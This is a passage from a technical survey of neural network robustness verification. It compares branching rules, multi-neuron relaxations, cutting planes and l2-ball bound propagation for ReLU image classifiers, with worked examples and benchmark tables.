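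On the hard Base problems, the GNN cut the average number of subproblems from 2,494 to 995 and the share of timeouts from 41% to 22%. It also halved the number of subproblems on the Wide and Deep networks, although it was not trained on either. These comparisons probably overstate its advantage somewhat, since Lu and Kumar used BaBSR to find epsilon values that were hard for BaBSR.

The GNN took 0.02 seconds to choose a ReLU on Base and 0.08 on Deep, which was negligible next to the time needed to solve a linear program. That time is not negligible for a verifier like β-CROWN, which averages under half a millisecond per subproblem on Base. Such a verifier also produces no linear program solution for the GNN to use, but a version trained without this information still needed only about half as many subproblems as BaBSR on a sample of hard problems. More seriously, the GNN trained on CIFAR-10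 did worse than BaBSR on all 20 MNIST problems that Lu and Kumar tried.

### Testing a shortlist

De Palma and colleagues took advantage of faster bounds to test real splits again, but only a few of them. Their rule, filtered smart branching (FSB), picks two ReLUs from each layer. One has the highest backup score t, and the other has the highest value of a variant of s that takes a minimum where BaBSR takes a maximum. For each candidate, FSB computes lower bounds for both subproblems, using CROWN and a similar method by Wong and Kolter and keeping the tighter result. It then splits the candidate for which

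min(L₁, L₂)

is largest, so a split that helps only one branch does badly.

Base has three hidden layers, so FSB tests at most six candidates and computes twelve pairs of quick bounds, while full strong branching solves 2,600 linear programs. De Palma and colleagues report that FSB is competitive with the learned rule and needs no training. FSB became the standard rule in α,β-CROWN, and the methods published in 2026 either build on it or use it as a reference.

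### Looking two splits ahead

A split can look good at first but lead to little further progress, or help only after another split. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a general procedure that simulates several splits in a row before choosing the first. FSB is the special case that simulates one split at every decision. The paper's version simulates two, but only near the top of the tree, where a poor choice does the most harm.

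In α,β-CROWN, the procedure takes the 15 ReLUs with the highest BaBSR scores and simulates splitting each. In both resulting subproblems it splits another ReLU, chosen by BaBSR, and measures how much the bounds have improved. If the two branches have scores S₁ and S₂, the procedure combines them as

S₁S₂ / (S₁ + S₂ + 1).

Scores of 5 and 5 give about 2.3, while 9 and 1 give only 0.8, so the formula favours balanced splits. The verifier then adds the candidate's immediate score to half of the formula's value. After five rounds, it goes back to FSB.

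The simulated splits can also produce lemmas, facts that hold for the whole problem whichever ReLU the verifier finally splits. The ReLU C from earlier has pre-activation 0.6 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 0.5). The triangles for A and B allow values as low as −0.15, so C appears unstable. If the verifier simulates splitting A, the lower bound on C's pre-activation is 0.6 in one branch and 0.1 in the other. Every input belongs to one of the branches, so the pre-activation is always at least 0.1 and C is stable.

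Davis and colleagues use these lemmas in Marabou, a CPU-based verifier descended from Reluplex, but not in α,β-CROWN. They consider the lemmas unsound there because tightening the bounds on one ReLU can make α-CROWN's bounds looser elsewhere. That seems too cautious, because although a looser bound may fail to produce a lemma, the lower of two valid bounds is still valid for the two branches together.

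The paper's headline figure of up to 57% more solved problems comes from Marabou on the NAP benchmark, which concerns patterns of neuron activity. With a 30-minute limit, lookahead raised the number solved from 30 to 47 out of 235. The gain depends heavily on the depth setting. Changing it from five to four or six reduced the number solved to 36, which is 20% more than without lookahead. Lemmas made no difference to the number solved on NAP, although they saved 33 seconds per solved problem on another benchmark.

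The CIFAR-10 results, all from α,β-CROWN, are much closer. The times in the table are averages over proofs that required branch and bound.

| Network | Problems | Time limit | Solved with FSB | Solved with lookahead | Time, FSB | Time, lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-ResNet | 72 | 360 s | 59 | 60 | 69.5 s | 64.3 s |
| CNN-A-Mix | 200 | 200 s | 83 | 83 | 19.1 s | 15.1 s |
| CNN-B-Adv | 200 | 450 s | 93 | 93 | 19.8 s | 16.5 s |

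Lookahead solved one more of the 472 problems and reduced average times by 8% to 21%. Davis and colleagues don't report epsilon or the number of subproblems, but Wang and colleagues had tested CNN-A-Mix and CNN-B-Adv at an epsilon of 2/255.

Most of the time saved seems to come from the first split. On CNN-A-Mix, one round of lookahead cut the average time to 16.2 seconds, and ten rounds cut it only to 15.0. But lookahead can waste time on easy problems. One that Marabou solved in 0.22 seconds took 2.48 with lookahead, while the time for a hard one fell from 538 seconds to 66.

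### Measuring the error where the proof fails

BaBSR's backup score uses the largest gap in a ReLU's triangle, which occurs where the pre-activation is zero. But the relaxation may have failed at an input where that ReLU's pre-activation is far from zero and the gap is small. In the running example, the lowest relaxed margin is at x = 0.5, where A's gap is 0.25 instead of its maximum of 0.5.

In their work on counterexample-guided branching, Li and colleagues measure the gap at the input responsible for the failure. This is the image that minimises the weighted sum of pixel values with which bound propagation ends, so each value is at its lower or upper limit, depending on the sign of its weight. If the real network classifies the resulting image correctly, the image is a spurious counterexample, which violates the property only in the relaxation. The verifier then runs the image through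 the network and scores each unstable ReLU by

(size of its weight in the bound) × (gap between the triangle's upper side and the true output at this image).

The score is zero if the bound uses the lower side of the triangle. α-CROWN can tune the slope of the lower line, but the upper side is fixed once l and u are known, so only a split can remove its error. Computing the bound already produces the weights, so the rule adds little work and doesn't test any splits.

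Li and colleagues describe two ReLUs with equal weights. The first has pre-activation bounds of −2 and 18, and the second has bounds of −4 and 4. At the spurious counterexample, their pre-activations are 8 and 0, so their relaxation gaps are 1 and 2. A rule that prefers wide ranges would split the first, although the second contributes twice the error. BaBSR's backup score would correctly choose the second, since the largest possible gaps are 1.8 and 2.

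Their tests of the individual components are more convincing. Using the largest gap instead of the gap at the counterexample, which makes the score similar to BaBSR's backup score, raised the average from 8 subproblems to 11,385 on Deep and from 52,884 to 96,097 on Wide. Counting errors on the lower side as well raised the average from 578 subproblems to 43,855 on the Base problems that both versions solved.

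### Skipping levels of the tree

A verifier can also save time by bounding fewer of the subproblems that its splitting rule creates. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that the lower bound usually rises with each split along a path down the tree. At some depth, which they call the verdict boundary, the bound becomes positive. Ordinary branch and bound reaches this depth one split at a time and computes a bound at every step.

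BMiner splits several of FSB's top-ranked ReLUs at once and bounds only the resulting deeper subproblem. If that bound is positive, a binary search finds the shallowest depth at which the proof still works. BMiner returns the branches it skipped to the list of unsolved subproblems, so the final proof covers every case.

One version tries depths that double each time. The other uses the bounds it has already computed to predict the boundary. If the bound is p₀ at the root and p after t splits, a straight line through the two values reaches zero at depth

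t·p₀ / (p₀ − p).

For example, if the bound rises from −0.6 to −0.4 in four splits, the next depth to try is 12. On paths of 16 to 40 splits in one problem, the predicting version computed an average of 6.3 bounds per path, compared with 11.2 for doubling.

Retuning the slopes can make a bound fall after a split, which would mislead such a search. Ren and colleagues found that this was rare in α,β-CROWN, where the bound never fell along 97% to 99% of paths on Base, Wide and Deep. The next table gives their results for 100 problems per network with a limit of 1,000 seconds. α,β-CROWN and BMiner use the same scores to rank the ReLUs. As in Lu and Kumar's benchmark, these networks have no single epsilon.

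| Network | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Proved by BMiner, predicting version | Average change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 83 | 85 | −17.9% |
| Wide | 70 | 72 | −17.0% |
| Deep | 71 | 76 | −18.1% |

The doubling version saved only about 4%. The predicting version was up to 8.4% slower on individual problems, because it sometimes overshot the boundary and had to search back. It saves most on long paths, so it helps little when a good splitting rule already keeps the tree small.

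### The rules compared with the same bounds

Li and colleagues ran three of the rules in α,β-CROWN on one graphics card, so differences between the rules come from the choice of splits and the time spent choosing them. The table shows the number of subproblems per problem.

| Network | Rule | Mean | Median | Mean time | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | BaBSR | 63,474 | 52 | 40.7 s | 5% |
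| Base | Counterexample-guided | 48,757 | 50 | 29.4 s | 4% |
| Base | FSB | 34,936 | 32 | 26.1 s | 3% |
| Wide | BaBSR | 33,533 | 5 | 25.2 s | 3% |
| Wide | Counterexample-guided | 52,884 | 4 | 30.9 s | 4% |
| Wide | FSB | 19,768 | 3 | 19.6 s | 2% |
| Deep | BaBSR | 1,699 | 1 | 9.8 s | 0% |
| Deep | Counterexample-guided | 8 | 0 | 7.1 s | 0% |
| Deep | FSB | 6 | 0 | 10.3 s | 0% |

On Deep, BaBSR needed over 200 times as many subproblems on average as either of the other rules, but its median was 1. A few problems therefore account for nearly all the difference, and even on those the extra subproblems added only a few seconds. FSB had the smallest trees on all three networks. The counterexample-guided rule was faster on Deep because it did not have to test candidates, but on Wide it did worse than BaBSR on average, despite a slightly lower median.

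On Base and Wide, FSB reduced the average number of subproblems by a little under half, which is like removing about one level from a full search tree. Switching from linear programs to β-CROWN gave the verifier time to search about eleven more levels on Base. Differences of orders of magnitude, as in the weak-ReLU example, occur mainly when a rule keeps making bad choices, and BaBSR already avoids most of those.

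The lookahead results also suggest that better choices alone will not settle many of the remaining images. The 83 and 93 problems solved on CNN-A-Mix and CNN-B-Adv are 41.5% and 46.5% of the total, the same verified accuracy β-CROWN reached on these networks in 2021. None of these studies computes the smallest possible tree for an unsolved problem, so a much better order of splits may exist. But a ReLU is a poor choice under any rule if splitting it barely improves the bound in either branch, and if this is true of every remaining ReLU, only a tighter relaxation can shorten the proof.

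## Constraints that tie several ReLUs together

The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains a ReLU's graph between given bounds l and u, so a method that relaxes each ReLU separately cannot be tighter unless those bounds change. Hadi Salman, Greg Yang and three co-authors described this limit in 2019, and later papers call it the convex relaxation barrier. Verifiers can overcome it by adding inequalities that involve several ReLUs at once. These inequalities have let verifiers decide images that faster bounds and better splits had left undecided, but each bound takes longer to compute.

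### What separate triangles leave out

The earlier one-input example shows the cause. Its margin is 0.6 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 0.5), with x between −1 and 1. The first ReLU, A, outputs a₁, and the second, B, outputs a₂. The triangles gave a lower bound of −0.15, at x = 0.5, although the true minimum is 0.1.

At x = 0.5, the triangles allow every pair (a₁, a₂) in the rectangle where a₁ is between 0.5 and 0.75 and a₂ is between 0 and 0.375. But both outputs depend on the same x, so the smallest convex set that contains all the true combinations of x, a₁ and a₂ allows fewer pairs. At x = 0.5, these pairs form a triangle with corners at (0.5, 0), (0.5, 0.25) and (0.75, 0.375), which has a third of the rectangle's area. The pair (0.75, 0), which produced the bound of −0.15, lies outside this triangle.

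One inequality is enough to exclude that pair. As x rises from 0 to 0.5, the difference a₁ − a₂ rises from 0 to 0.5, and after that it stays constant. So

a₁ − a₂ ≤ 0.5

for every permitted x, and the margin is at least 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. This is exact, and the verifier doesn't need to split anything.

*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) measures how much inequalities on groups of ReLUs help verify two CIFAR-10 networks, ResNet6-A and ResNet6-B. Both have the same layers and 10,340 ReLUs, but ResNet6-B was trained against larger perturbations. With epsilon at 1/255 and no splitting, relaxing each ReLU separately proved 30 of the first 100 test images robust on ResNet6-A. Adding the group inequalities raised this to 39 and increased the time per image from 0.4 to 13.2 seconds. On ResNet6-B, the number of images proved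 robust rose from 58 to 61.

An attack had failed on 75 images for ResNet6-A and 71 for ResNet6-B, so at most that many could be verified. The group inequalities closed only part of the gap to these limits, and a complete verifier still has to split the problem into cases.

### Groups of ReLUs in the same layer

The inequalities in that experiment come from PRIMA, an incomplete verifier by Mark Niklas Müller and others. PRIMA takes small groups of ReLUs in one layer and computes linear inequalities that their pre-activations and outputs jointly satisfy. Computing the smallest convex set for a group is slow, so PRIMA approximates it. The relaxation of the whole layer consists of the points that satisfy the inequalities of every group.

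A related method, the tighter-than-triangle relaxation from the earlier comparison on Base, Wide and Deep, connects a ReLU's output to the separate inputs of its weighted sum. Each inequality covers several inputs but only one output. According to Ferrari and colleagues, neither these inequalities nor PRIMA's are always tighter in theory, but PRIMA's give better results in practice.

MN-BaB, the verifier that Ferrari and colleagues built, uses PRIMA's inequalities inside branch and bound. It adds them to bound propagation in the same way as β-CROWN adds splits, with a multiplier γ that is zero or more. In the example, a₁ − a₂ − 0.5 is never positive, so adding γ times this expression can only lower the margin:

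0.6 − a₁ + a₂ ≥ 0.6 − a₁ + a₂ + γ(a₁ − a₂ − 0.5).

At γ = 0, the bound is −0.15, as before with the triangles alone. Between 0 and 1 it is −0.15 + 0.25γ, and at γ = 1 the two outputs cancel, leaving 0.1. Raising γ further lowers the bound again. On a real network, MN-BaB applies the group inequalities at each ReLU layer, then replaces the ReLUs with straight lines, then adds the multipliers for splits. It tunes all these numbers together by gradient ascent on a GPU.

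The multipliers also help choose the next split. BaBSR and FSB estimate the benefit of a split without considering group inequalities, so Ferrari and colleagues designed a new rule, active constraint score branching (ACS). For each ReLU, ACS adds up how strongly the inequalities with positive multipliers depend on that ReLU's input and output. It then divides this score by the estimated amount of computation the split requires. A split in a late layer requires less because the verifier recomputes bounds only in the layers after the split.

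The table shows what each part contributed on the first 100 test images, with a limit of 600 seconds per image.

| Group inequalities | Branching rule | ResNet6-A | ResNet6-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | BaBSR | 42% / 247 s | 61% / 78 s |
| yes | BaBSR | 47% / 213 s | 63% / 66 s |
| yes | FSB | 45% / 240 s | 64% / 67 s |
| yes | ACS | 51% / 186 s | 65% / 52 s |
| yes | ACS, adjusted for cost | 55% / 171 s | 67% / 38 s |

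Ferrari and colleagues report that the group inequalities reduced the number of subproblems by two to three orders of magnitude. With BaBSR, however, the inequalities added only five proved images on ResNet6-A and two on ResNet6-B. The new branching rule and the adjustment for computational effort together added more proved images than the inequalities did.

### Cutting planes from a mixed-integer solver

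PRIMA's inequalities cover a single layer. General-purpose mixed-integer solvers use a broader type, called cutting planes or cuts, to tighten a relaxation before branching. A cut can combine variables from any layers, including the binary variable b that is 1 when a ReLU is active and 0 otherwise.

Cuts on these binary variables can be powerful. Suppose a network has two inputs, x and y, each between −1 and 1, and two ReLUs, D and E, with pre-activations x + y − 1.2 and x − y − 1.2. Both pre-activations range from −3.2 to 0.8. The margin is 1 minus the sum of the ReLUs' outputs. The pre-activations add up to 2x − 2.4, which is at most −0.4, so D and E cannot both be active. At most one output is positive, and it is at most 0.8, so the smallest margin is 0.2.

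The triangles miss this. At x = 1 and y = 0, both pre-activations are −0.2 and both true outputs are zero, but each triangle allows an output of 0.6. The bound on the margin is therefore −0.2. In the mixed-integer encoding, an output of 0.6 requires b = 0.75 for each ReLU. The cut

b(D) + b(E) ≤ 1

excludes this point, because the two values add up to 1.5. Each output is at most 0.8 times its b, so with the cut the outputs total at most 0.8 and the bound rises to the exact 0.2.

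Earlier versions of bound propagation could not use such a cut because they had eliminated the binary variables. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced GCP-CROWN, a version that keeps them. It accepts any linear inequality on pre-activations, outputs and binary variables, and gives each inequality a multiplier to tune.

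The cuts come from CPLEX, a commercial mixed-integer solver, with its branching disabled so that it only searches for cuts. One copy runs on the CPU for each rival class while branch and bound runs on the GPU. Before each round of splitting, the verifier adds any new cuts to its bound computation. The cuts hold for the whole problem, so they remain valid in every subproblem. If CPLEX finds no cuts, the method is the same as β-CROWN.

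The verifier starts with the subproblems closest to a proof and leaves the hardest, which most verifiers try first, until its cuts have improved.

Zhang and colleagues tested GCP-CROWN on the Base, Wide and Deep networks, using the same 100 problems per network that β-CROWN had run on. They also ran Gurobi as a complete mixed-integer solver, with tight pre-activation bounds from α-CROWN. Each cell shows the average time, the average number of subproblems and the share of problems that timed out after one hour.

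| Network | β-CROWN | Gurobi with α-CROWN bounds | GCP-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 118 s / 208,018 / 3% | 336 s / 8,523 / 3% | 4.1 s / 2,581 / 0% |
| Wide | 78 s / 116,913 / 2% | 204 s / 2,030 / 0% | 3.0 s / 2,095 / 0% |
| Deep | 5.7 s / 41 / 0% | 77 s / 1,364 / 0% | 3.9 s / 111 / 0% |

GCP-CROWN was the first verifier to solve the whole set, and it took at most a few minutes on any problem. Most of the improvement on Base comes from the three problems that β-CROWN did not solve within an hour.

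Cuts also helped more than better splitting. On a competition benchmark of 72 problems for CIFAR-10 residual networks, Zhang and colleagues solved 63 using cuts, with a 300-second limit. The lookahead splitting rule of Davis and colleagues solved 60 with a 360-second limit.

GCP-CROWN's weakness is its mixed-integer solver, which may not find any cuts in time on a larger network. On CNN-B-Adv, which has about 16,600 ReLUs, GCP-CROWN proved 49.0% of the images robust, only 1.5 percentage points more than β-CROWN. On much larger networks for other image datasets, with 14 to 32 million parameters, the solver's cuts brought no improvement.

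### Cuts from branches already proved

Branch and bound produces facts that could serve as cuts without a separate solver. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, collect them with a method called BICCOS. Whenever the verifier proves a subproblem, no counterexample can have that combination of phases. Ordinary branch and bound discards the subproblem and uses this information nowhere else. BICCOS turns it into an inequality:

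(sum of b over the ReLUs set active) − (sum of b over the ReLUs set inactive) ≤ (number set active) − 1.

Suppose the verifier restricts D and E to be active. No input satisfies both restrictions, so β-CROWN can prove the subproblem. Two ReLUs are active and none is inactive, so the formula gives b(D) + b(E) ≤ 1, which is the cut from the previous example. If the verifier had instead proved the subproblem with D active and E inactive, the cut would have been b(D) − b(E) ≤ 0.

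The subproblem for a proved combination may still contain real images, all with positive margins, which the cut then excludes. A bound computed with such cuts can therefore be higher than the true smallest margin. The proof is still valid because any counterexample would satisfy every cut, so a positive bound rules out all counterexamples.

However, these cuts are useless in the search tree that produced them. Any other subproblem in the tree differs from the proved one in the phase of at least one ReLU, at the split where their paths separated. That difference alone satisfies the cut. For example, suppose the proved path makes a third ReLU, W, inactive before making D and E active. The cut is

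b(D) + b(E) − b(W) ≤ 1.

In the branch where W is active, b(W) is 1, so the cut only requires b(D) + b(E) to be at most 2, which is always true.

Zhou and colleagues solve this by shortening the cuts. They rank the splits on a proved path by how much each one raised the bound. They keep every split with a positive multiplier, drop some of the lowest-ranked remaining splits, and compute the bound again. If the bound is still positive, the shorter list gives a stronger cut, and they repeat this until the proof fails. In the example, D and E cannot both be active, whether or not W is. Dropping W leaves b(D) + b(E) ≤ 1, which also helps in W's active branch. Each ReLU removed from a cut doubles the number of phase combinations that the cut excludes.

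For the same reason, BICCOS examines the tree level by level instead of going deep into one branch. Subproblems near the top have few splits, so they give short cuts. Before the main search, BICCOS also grows several shallow trees that start with different splits. A cut from one tree can help in another even if it hasn't been shortened. After a short time, BICCOS keeps only the tree it has expanded most often.

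On CNN-B-Adv, shortened cuts alone raised verified accuracy from β-CROWN's 47.5% to 52.0%, and the shallow trees added another 0.5 points, or one image out of 200. The default version, which chooses automatically whether to use the shallow trees and CPLEX's cuts, reached 54.5%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this figure to the shallow trees, but their results for the separate components don't support that. On the four smaller CNN-A networks, shortened cuts alone did about as well as CPLEX's cuts, differing by at most one percentage point in either direction.

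### Verified accuracy and the remaining gap

The first comparison, from Ferrari and colleagues, covers 1,000 images for ConvSmall and ConvBig and 100 for each residual network, with time limits from 360 to 600 seconds. PRIMA ran as part of ERAN, a verifier that also uses a partial mixed-integer encoding. Attacks again provide the upper limit.

| Network | ReLUs | Epsilon | PRIMA | β-CROWN | MN-BaB | Upper limit |
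|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvSmall | 4,852 | 2/255 | 47.2% / 54 s | 46.3% / 18 s | 45.8% / 18 s | 48.1% |
| ConvBig | 62,464 | 2/255 | 48.2% / 128 s | 50.3% / 55 s | 51.5% / 37 s | 55.0% |
| ResNet6-A | 10,340 | 1/255 | 45% / 115 s | 52% / 263 s | 55% / 171 s | 75% |
| ResNet6-B | 10,340 | 1/255 | 66% / 49 s | 67% / 106 s | 67% / 38 s | 71% |
| ResNet8-A | 11,364 | 1/255 | 11% / 363 s | 18% / 497 s | 23% / 371 s | 70% |

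MN-BaB's lead on ConvBig is doubtful. The β-CROWN figures for ConvSmall and ConvBig come from a workshop version of the work by Wang and colleagues, who elsewhere report 51.6% in 15.3 seconds on ConvBig. The gain of up to 28% that Ferrari and colleagues claim is the increase from 18 to 23 images on ResNet8-A.

The second comparison, from Zhou and colleagues, uses 200 images per network and an epsilon of 2/255. The ReLU count for CNN-B follows from its layer shapes, assuming that both convolutional layers halve the image.

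| Network | ReLUs | PRIMA | MN-BaB | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A-Adv | 6,244 | 41.5% / 4.8 s | 42.5% / 68 s | 45.5% / 5.2 s | 48.5% / 4.8 s | 49.0% / 4.3 s | 50.0% |
| CNN-A-Adv-4 | 6,244 | 45.0% / 4.9 s | 46.0% / 38 s | 46.5% / 0.8 s | 48.0% / 1.5 s | 48.5% / 1.8 s | 49.5% |
| CNN-A-Mix | 6,244 | 37.5% / 34 s | 35.0% / 140 s | 42.5% / 4.8 s | 47.5% / 9.7 s | 48.5% / 10.3 s | 53.0% |
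| CNN-A-Mix-4 | 6,244 | 48.5% / 7.0 s | 49.0% / 71 s | 51.0% / 0.8 s | 54.5% / 3.8 s | 56.0% / 5.2 s | 57.5% |
| CNN-B-Adv | 16,634 | 38.0% / 344 s | – | 47.5% / 6.4 s | 49.0% / 10.1 s | 54.5% / 17.8 s | 65.0% |
| CNN-B-Adv-4 | 16,634 | 53.5% / 44 s | – | 56.0% / 3.2 s | 58.5% / 8.3 s | 62.0% / 9.6 s | 63.5% |

Only the times for β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS are comparable with one another, because all three had a limit of 200 seconds per image, while MN-BaB had 600 and the limit for PRIMA is unknown. The three averages must have excluded images that reached the limit, because the 17.5% of images that β-CROWN left undecided on CNN-B-Adv would alone add 35 seconds to an average over all images.

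Across these six networks, β-CROWN left 99 of the 1,200 images neither proved robust nor successfully attacked. GCP-CROWN reduced this number to 65 and BICCOS to 40. More than half of those 40 are on CNN-B-Adv.

The number of ReLUs does not explain which networks have large gaps. ConvBig has 62,464 ReLUs and a gap of 3.5 percentage points between MN-BaB and the upper limit. ResNet8-A has less than a fifth as many ReLUs and a smaller epsilon, but its gap is 47 points. ResNet6-A and ResNet6-B have identical layers, but the gap is 20 points on ResNet6-A and 4 on ResNet6-B. ResNet6-A was trained with less emphasis on robustness and is more accurate on unaltered images (84% against 79%).

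More time alone would probably close little of the gap. Davis and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on CNN-B-Adv with FSB, no cuts and a limit of 450 seconds per image, and proved 46.5% of the images robust. Zhou and colleagues proved 47.5% with the same approach and a 200-second limit, though perhaps on faster hardware. MN-BaB had three times as long as β-CROWN on the CNN-A networks and still proved fewer images on all four. These studies did not try limits of many hours. Some of the undecided images may also have counterexamples that the attacks missed, and no tighter relaxation could prove those images robust.

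### When a tighter bound is worth its cost

A bound that takes c times as long to compute saves time only if it reduces the number of subproblems by more than a factor of c. In a full search tree, this means removing more than log₂ c levels. On Base, the relaxation tighter than triangles took about 70 times as long per subproblem as β-CROWN, so it had to remove about 6.1 levels to break even, and it removed slightly fewer.

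GCP-CROWN did much better. On Base, it needed 81 times fewer subproblems than β-CROWN, though each took nearly three times as long. Dividing average times by average numbers of subproblems gives about 1.6 milliseconds per subproblem for GCP-CROWN and 0.6 for β-CROWN. The true difference in time per subproblem is uncertain because the hardware may differ and the 1.6 milliseconds include the solver's startup time.

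These constraints save little work on easy problems. GCP-CROWN examined more subproblems than β-CROWN on Deep, where the search trees were already small. MN-BaB's group inequalities and new branching rule had little effect on easy properties of ResNet6-A, but harder ones took up to 33 times as long without them.

A verifier can also reduce computation by tightening the relaxation of only part of the network. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) choose two or three neurons in one layer and compute joint inequalities only for those. They adapt a branching rule to choose them, since a neuron worth splitting probably has a loose relaxation.

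The method then tries linear combinations of the chosen outputs, with coefficients of −1, 0 or 1. For d neurons, 3^d − 2d − 1 combinations involve at least two of them, which is 4 for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. For each combination, it computes an upper bound under every choice of phases and keeps the highest one. In the example with A and B, the largest value of a₁ − a₂ is 0 when both are inactive and 0.5 in the other two possible cases, so the inequality is a₁ − a₂ ≤ 0.5. Finally, it solves linear programs with the new inequalities to tighten the bounds of other neurons.

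Shmuel and Katz added this to Marabou and used it only before the first split, because repeating it for every subproblem would take too long. They ran 344 robustness problems on small, fully connected MNIST networks, with a time limit of nearly four hours each. Marabou solved 202 problems with separate relaxations, in an average of 751 seconds per solved problem. It solved 301 with joint inequalities on a few chosen neurons, in an average of 619 seconds, and 94 with joint inequalities on nearly all neurons, in an average of 4,622 seconds. On many easy problems, Marabou was faster with separate relaxations.

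The largest gain was on a network with eight layers of 100 neurons, where the number of problems solved rose from 33 to 98 out of 100. With inequalities on nearly all neurons, Marabou solved none of them. But the networks use other activation functions instead of or alongside ReLUs, and none classifies CIFAR-10 images. The version that covers nearly all neurons is also Shmuel and Katz's own, and they have not yet compared their method with PRIMA or β-CROWN.

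## Perturbations measured by Euclidean distance or by number of pixels

The results so far mostly concern perturbations that can change every pixel value by up to epsilon, independently of the others. The same verifiers may prove far fewer images robust when the limit is on the Euclidean size of the change, even on a network of the same size. With epsilon at 2/255, β-CROWN and BICCOS proved 45.5% and 49.0% of images robust on the 6,244-ReLU network CNN-A-Adv, close to the upper limit of 50.0%. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, ran both verifiers on a network with the same name and layout, but limited the Euclidean size of the change to 32/255. β-CROWN proved 12.5% of images robust and BICCOS 13.5%, although the upper limit was higher, at 63.5%, so more images may be robust to this kind of change.

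The Euclidean size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all 3,072 values. The images within a given Euclidean distance, or radius, of the original form an ℓ2 ball. At a radius of 32/255, one value can move by 32 steps of 1/255 if nothing else changes, or every value can move by about 0.58 of a step. An epsilon of 2/255 lets every value move by up to two steps at once, so neither set contains the other.

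### A ball and the box around it

The smallest box around a ball of radius ρ lets each coordinate change by up to ρ, so in n dimensions its corners are √n × ρ from the centre. The ball fills 79% of the box in two dimensions but 0.25% in ten. For a CIFAR-10 image, the corners are about 55 times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball.

Bound propagation can work with the ball of images directly, without replacing it with a box. It ends with a weighted sum of pixel values, whose minimum over a ball of radius ρ is the value at the centre minus ρ times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The looseness arises earlier, because the verifier chooses each ReLU's straight line from the range of a single pre-activation. The lines must therefore hold over the whole box of pre-activations, including corners that no permitted image can reach.

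Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, illustrate this with two pre-activations, x₁ and x₂, that range over a ball of radius 1 around zero. The function to bound is

−ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂).

Its true minimum is −1.41, where both pre-activations are about 0.71. Each one ranges from −1 to 1, so the upper side of each triangle is (x + 1)/2, and bound propagation uses the line

−½x₁ − ½x₂ − 1.

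The minimum of this line over the ball is −1.71, but the constant −1 is lower than it needs to be. With a constant of −0.71, the line still lies on or below the function everywhere in the ball, and its minimum is exactly −1.41.

With n ReLUs instead of two, the box requires a constant of −n/2 and the ball requires −√n/2, which is √n times smaller in magnitude. For 100 ReLUs, bound propagation gives −55, although the true minimum is −10. Chiu and colleagues prove that √n is the largest possible improvement in the constant for a single layer with a ball centred at zero. They have no such formula for full networks and rely on measurements.

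### Adding the joint limit to bound propagation

SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes from α-CROWN and computes a better constant. It uses the same idea as β-CROWN's multipliers for splits. Everywhere inside a ball around zero,

x₁² + x₂² + … − ρ² ≤ 0.

Adding λ/2 times this expression, for any positive λ, can therefore only lower the function. The expression has one squared term per neuron, so the verifier can minimise over each neuron separately with a formula. In the two-neuron example, the resulting constant is

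−½ × (λ + 1/(2λ)).

Setting λ to 1 gives −0.75, which is better than −1, and the best value, about 0.71, gives −0.71. The verifier tunes λ together with the slopes, and each layer needs only one extra number.

SDP-CROWN is named after semidefinite programming, which Chiu and colleagues used to derive its formula. Ordinary semidefinite verifiers use a matrix of n² variables for a layer of n neurons, and their running time grows roughly with the cube of n, so they are impractical beyond about 10,000 neurons. On small networks, they can still give much tighter bounds than SDP-CROWN. On an MNIST network with 200 ReLUs, a full semidefinite verifier proved 53% of images robust in about 18 minutes each, while SDP-CROWN proved 32.5% in 2.5 seconds each. β-CROWN also did better than SDP-CROWN, with 36%, presumably because 200 ReLUs are few enough for splitting to make up for loose bounds.

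In deeper layers, SDP-CROWN needs a ball or similar shape that contains all possible pre-activations. It can calculate one from the largest factor by which each layer's weights stretch distances. Multiplying these factors gives an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, the most the output can move per unit of movement in the input. If the factors are large, the balls soon become too big to be useful.

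For this reason, Chiu and colleagues retrained all their networks to have a small Lipschitz bound. Their CNN-A has the same layout as CNN-A-Adv, but its Lipschitz bound is 0.99 instead of 632. Their CNN-B also shares only its layout with CNN-B-Adv, so we can infer little from its results about how hard the adversarially trained network would be to verify.

### Keeping the tilt of the set

Even when the pixels range over a ball, the pre-activations usually do not. Suppose two inputs x₁ and x₂ range over a ball of radius 1, and a layer computes

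z₁ = x₁ + 0.1x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − 0.1x₂.

The two pre-activations never differ by more than 0.2, so the possible pairs fill a thin ellipse tilted at 45 degrees. SDP-CROWN can use only ellipses whose axes line up with z₁ and z₂. Here it produces a circle of radius 1.41, which allows a difference of 2. That is ten times the true limit, and the box around the true ellipse is no better.

Chiu and colleagues introduced affine-image propagation in 2026. The method adds the constraint that the pre-activations must come from applying the layer's actual weights to a point in the previous layer's set. This describes the possible pre-activations exactly in the first layer, and the only errors in later layers' sets are those inherited from earlier layers.

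Using this constraint in full would require a semidefinite condition on a large matrix. The new method replaces it with a stricter but easier-to-check condition that compares each diagonal entry with the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. In a convolutional layer, two inputs produce a nonzero entry only if some position of the filter covers both, so most entries are zero and the GPU can skip them.

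The method also tunes the slopes freely. SDP-CROWN uses slopes from α-CROWN, which optimizes them for a box, and the best line over a box may not be the best over a smaller set.

The new method replaces only the bound computation in α,β-CROWN's branch and bound. Each split adds a β multiplier as before, and each subproblem starts from the values tuned for its parent. The verifier computes the term that takes the most computation once, for the whole problem, and reuses it in every subproblem.

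### Results on CIFAR-10

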